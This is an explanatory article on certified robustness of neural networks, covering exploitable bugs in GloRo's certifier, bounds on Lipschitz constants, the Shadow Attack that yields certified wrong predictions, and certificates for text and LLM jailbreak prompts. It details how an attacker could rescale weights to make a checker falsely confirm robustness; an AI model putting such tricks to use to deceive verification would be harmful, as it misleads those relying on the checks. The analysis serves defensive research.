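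Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published code for GloRo, the method that adds a "not certified" class to a network's scores. They found three flaws and showed how an attacker could exploit each.

In their most striking demonstration, they trained an ordinary network to 98.45% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with no attempt at robustness. They then halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer, doubled all those in the last layer, and repeated this several times. ReLU(z/2) is half of ReLU(z), so if the layers add no constants, the two changes cancel and the network's scores stay the same. But GloRo's certifier now reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Among the test images it had declared robust, Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within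 that radius for 8,682. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. (Brau and colleagues write that the share of images with adversarial examples was even greater than 98.42%, which doesn't match this count.)

The error came from how the code estimated each layer's Lipschitz constant. It used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM, where M is the layer's weight matrix, and rescales the result to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the code divided by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹. If the weights are tiny, the vector's length is far below 10⁻⁹, so the rescaled vector is much too short and the estimate is too low. In a toy example with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the estimate was about 6% below the true constant. The certified radius is the margin divided by a multiple of this constant, so an estimate that is too low makes the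 radius too large.

An attacker could publish a network with rescaled weights and claim it is robust. Anyone who checked the claim with this code would wrongly confirm it.

The second flaw was in how GloRo's code handled ties. GloRo computes the extra class's score from the rivals of the top class, so the code excluded the top class by setting its entry to −∞. But it did the same to every class that tied with the top one. If all the classes tied, no rival was left, and the code certified the image at any radius, even though the image lay exactly on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, by searching for images that made every score zero.

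The third flaw was rounding. Computers usually store a network's numbers in a 32-bit format that loses accuracy below about 10⁻³⁸. For a toy network with weights of that size, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified every input at every radius.

### Bounding the constant from above

Even if these bugs were fixed, stopping power iteration early would still give a radius that is too large. The true constant is the largest factor by which M stretches any vector, but power iteration estimates it using the factor for one particular vector, so the estimate approaches the constant from below.

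If M doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, its Lipschitz constant is 2. Power iteration starting from the vector (1, 1) gives estimates of 1.581, then 1.955, then 1.997. Starting from (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1, which makes the certified radius twice as large as it should be. A random starting vector makes this failure very unlikely, but small errors still multiply across layers. If the estimates for 20 layers are each 1% too low, the certified radii are 22% too large.

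This concern also applies to some of the best results on CIFAR-10. According to Hu and colleagues, LiResNet uses power iteration, and the larger CHORD LiResNet uses it for its convolutions. Running many more iterations after training would make the error very small, but would not turn the estimate into an upper bound.

Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm:

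1. Replace M with MᵀM, which squares every stretch factor.
2. Repeat this n times, so that the largest factor dominates the others.
3. Compute the Frobenius norm of the result and take its 2ⁿ-th root.

For the same example, the values after zero, one and two repetitions are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. Stopping early is safe because it only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary.

The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for checking proofs that code meets its specification. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. When it shortens a fraction to 16 decimal places, it adds a bound on the error so that the result is not too small, and it computes square roots with a method that approaches the answer from above. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra. The table compares the certifier with GloRo's own code on normally trained networks.

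| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, verified program | Difference from GloRo's code | Time to bound the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | −0.01 points | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | −0.03 points | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | −0.22 points | 19 hours |

The program computes the constants once per network, and each image then takes about 8 milliseconds. The small differences suggest that the flaws in GloRo's code had little effect on published results for honestly trained networks. The main danger is someone deliberately deceiving the certifier.

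The verified program handles only dense ReLU layers without bias terms, so it can't yet check the record-setting CIFAR-10 networks, which use convolutions. Its proof also applies to a network that computes with exact numbers, but the network a user runs rounds at every step. Tobler and colleagues list closing this gap as a main task for future work.

### Low-precision training

Rounding matters more for LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16. This format keeps only two or three significant digits, so storing a number can change it by up to 0.4%. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training, not just during certification.

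The scores in the earlier example were 3.10 and 2.80, and neighbouring bfloat16 numbers in this range are 1/64 apart. Rounding the two scores could change the margin by up to 1/64 and the radius by about 5%. A certifier can avoid this by computing the scores in a more precise format.

Errors in the trained matrices would remain. LipNeXt projects its matrices back to orthogonality once per epoch, but rounding the projected weights makes them slightly non-orthogonal again. A network with 32 blocks performs 96 multiplications by matrices that are supposed to preserve length. If each could stretch a vector by 0.1% (an illustrative figure), together they could stretch it by about 10%, and every certificate would need a margin about 10% larger.

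Requiring a 10% larger margin would lower the CIFAR-10 certified accuracy of the LipNeXt with 256 million weights by about 1.4 points at radius 36/255, more than half of its lead over BRONet. This estimate assumes that certified accuracy falls linearly between 36/255 and 72/255. Converting the final weights to high precision and computing an upper bound on each matrix's Lipschitz constant could settle whether the larger margin is needed. The main text of the LipNeXt paper does not report this check.

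### Changes outside the certified ball

Even a sound certificate covers only changes within its radius, measured in its own norm. Many changes that hardly affect how a picture looks are far larger than that radius. The table gives the Euclidean length of three changes to a CIFAR-10 image.

| Change | Length | Multiple of 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 5 grey levels | 1.09 | 8 |
| Put a white sticker of 5 by 5 pixels on a black area | 8.66 | 61 |
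| Move a vertical edge between black and white by one pixel | 9.80 | 69 |

A slight rotation moves all the edges in a photograph, and fog or rain alters most of its pixels. Protection against such changes needs separate certificates. A certificate for rotations, for instance, would have to cover every image that a given range of angles can produce.

An attacker can also use large changes to get a certificate for a wrong prediction. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which sets no limit on the norm of the change. To keep the change inconspicuous, the attack penalises large average shifts in any colour channel, sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and different changes to red, green and blue. The resulting change is mostly a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas.

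At each step, the attack on randomized smoothing adds noise to 400 copies of the changed image and adjusts the change so that the classifier assigns all of them to the same wrong class. A near-unanimous vote for that class produces a large certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the version that may change the three colours separately succeeded on every test image for which the classifier had made a prediction. The table shows the average certified radius of natural and attacked images.

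| Dataset | Noise level σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images had larger certified radii on average across noise levels, but on ImageNet this was true only at σ = 0.25. To save time, they tried only ten wrong classes per image on ImageNet, so a full search might produce larger radii.

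The attack also worked against networks trained with interval bounds. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the eight larger networks gave correct, certified predictions for an average of 28.8% of natural CIFAR-10 images, and wrong but certified predictions for 32.7% of attacked images.

All these certificates are valid. If a classifier certifies the original image at radius R and the attacked image at radius r, and assigns them different classes, the two images must be more than R + r apart. Otherwise some image would lie within both radii and need both classes. With radii of 0.47 and 0.65, the averages for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the attack must change the image by more than 1.12. Spread evenly, a change of that size alters each pixel value by only about 5 grey levels, which a viewer could easily miss if the change is smooth.

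Certificates can help an attacker who wants to stay close to the original image, because anyone who knows the image's certified radius can skip all smaller changes. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that exploits certificates, and reports that the attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the change by more than 10%.

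### When the radius is too large

A certificate can also cover changes that alter the correct label. If a permitted change turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5, a classifier that is robust to this change must label both pictures 3. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call the second picture an invariance adversarial example, because the classifier is wrong by not changing its prediction.

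The researchers tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, which allows each pixel to change by up to 102 grey levels. To alter a digit automatically, they searched for the closest digit of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to change the original within that limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unmodified ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

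By this measure, 37% of the automatic changes and 88% of the handmade ones turned the digit into a different one. The certified network still gave the original label to 96% of the automatic examples, so it agreed with the viewers on only 63% of them. It agreed with the viewers on 12% of the handmade examples. The 87% figure was mathematically correct, but it measured agreement with labels that no longer fitted the changed images.

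Robust training made this problem worse. On the automatically generated examples that changed the viewers' label, an undefended network agreed with the viewers 51% of the time, while the robust networks it was compared with agreed 8% to 27% of the time. A network can become this insensitive and still do well on the test set because MNIST digits are unusually uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

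Choosing a better radius can't fully solve the problem. Suppose one change of length 2 alters an image's true class, while a different change of length 3 does not. A guarantee with a radius below 2 doesn't cover the second change, and a guarantee with a radius of 2 or more requires the classifier to keep the same label after the first, when that label is wrong. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of ℓ2 length 19, the same length as random noise that viewers can barely see.

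A different distance measure could avoid the conflict only if every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone with such a measure could classify every image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled example, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing the measure is as hard as solving the classification problem.

Excessive invariance is probably a minor problem at the ℓ2 radii used for Lipschitz networks. A radius of 1 on ImageNet is far below 19, and 36/255 on CIFAR-10 is even smaller. This is less certain for the larger ℓ∞ radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues found in a human study that some images had lost their original class at 8/255.

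### What a user can infer

Suppose a user receives an image that a classifier labels "ship" with a certified radius of 0.2. If someone altered the original photograph by at most 0.2, the original lies within the certified radius of the received image, so the classifier would label it "ship" too. The user can therefore rule out that an alteration that small caused the prediction. The certificate gives no evidence about whether someone made a larger alteration, or whether "ship" is the correct label for the original.

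Error rates measured on test images, such as the 8.8% for the best LOT network's certified predictions, don't apply to images chosen by an attacker. In the Shadow Attack, the classifier mislabels every successful image and gives many of them large radii, so a large radius doesn't show that an image is genuine. *Et Tu Certifications* warns that presenting certified classifiers as robust to adversarial examples can give users a false sense of security.

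### Certificates for text

Changes to text are discrete, so researchers measure them by counting edits. The Hamming distance counts substituted words, and the Levenshtein distance also counts insertions and deletions. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher that bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an extension of the Levenshtein distance. The method then computes a certified radius, measured in edits, in a single pass through the network.

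Other methods adapt randomized smoothing. In one scheme, the program keeps s randomly chosen words of an n-word text, masks the rest, classifies the result, and takes a majority vote over many such samples. If an attacker substitutes d words, the probability that at least one of them is among the words kept is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. In all other cases the classifier sees the same masked text as before, so no class's share of the vote can change by more than Δ. The prediction is safe if the leading class is ahead by more than 2Δ. With 20 words, of which the program keeps 4, 2Δ is 0.74 for two substitutions and 1.02 for three. A class that leads by 95% to 5% therefore has a certified radius of two words, and even a unanimous vote couldn't certify three.

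*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to large language models. It first uses a language model to select the most important words and discards the rest. It then replaces some of the remaining words with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning, and keeps only the largest group. The language model classifies each text in that group, and the majority label is the final prediction.

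This design limits the guarantee because the program computes the radius for the shortened text, but an attacker changes the full text and might influence which words the model keeps. The synonyms also weaken the argument above. Each synonym depends on the word it replaces, so a substituted word can affect the vote even when the program has masked it. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a "stability" factor between 0 and 1, which can only enlarge the certified radius. The guarantee therefore requires a proof that this factor is valid for every possible substitution.

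The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Deleting one word turns "the food was not good" into "the food was good", so a classifier certified against that deletion would give opposite reviews the same label. A paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing nearly every word, which puts it outside any small radius. Wang and colleagues motivate their work with an example in which a language model's rating of a sentence about an airline's "thoughtful" response to delays changes from positive to mixed when they replace "thoughtful" with "polite". They treat this as an error, but "polite" is fainter praise, and some readers might also rate the new sentence as mixed.

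Wang and colleagues also test their method against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety rules. An attacker who writes the whole prompt isn't limited to a few substitutions, so a certificate for small edits covers only variants of prompts that the classifier already handles correctly. The certificate also applies only to a label chosen from a fixed list, not to the wording of a free-form answer.

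### The defenders' reply

Defenders of certification answer that a sound certificate holds against every attack it covers, including those nobody has invented yet. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the arms race over empirical defences. For example, no future ℓ2 attack of length 0.3 can bring the verified MNIST network's robust accuracy below 95.40%, apart from the effects of rounding when the network runs.

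This reply is correct, and none of the attacks on images described here contradicts it. The Shadow Attack exceeds the certified radius, and the attacks on GloRo exploit errors that its developers can fix. But a real attacker has no reason to stay within the threat model, and one who can upload any image does not have to. Certificates are most useful where something other than the classifier limits the size of the change, for example when the input comes from a sensor whose measurement error has a known maximum.
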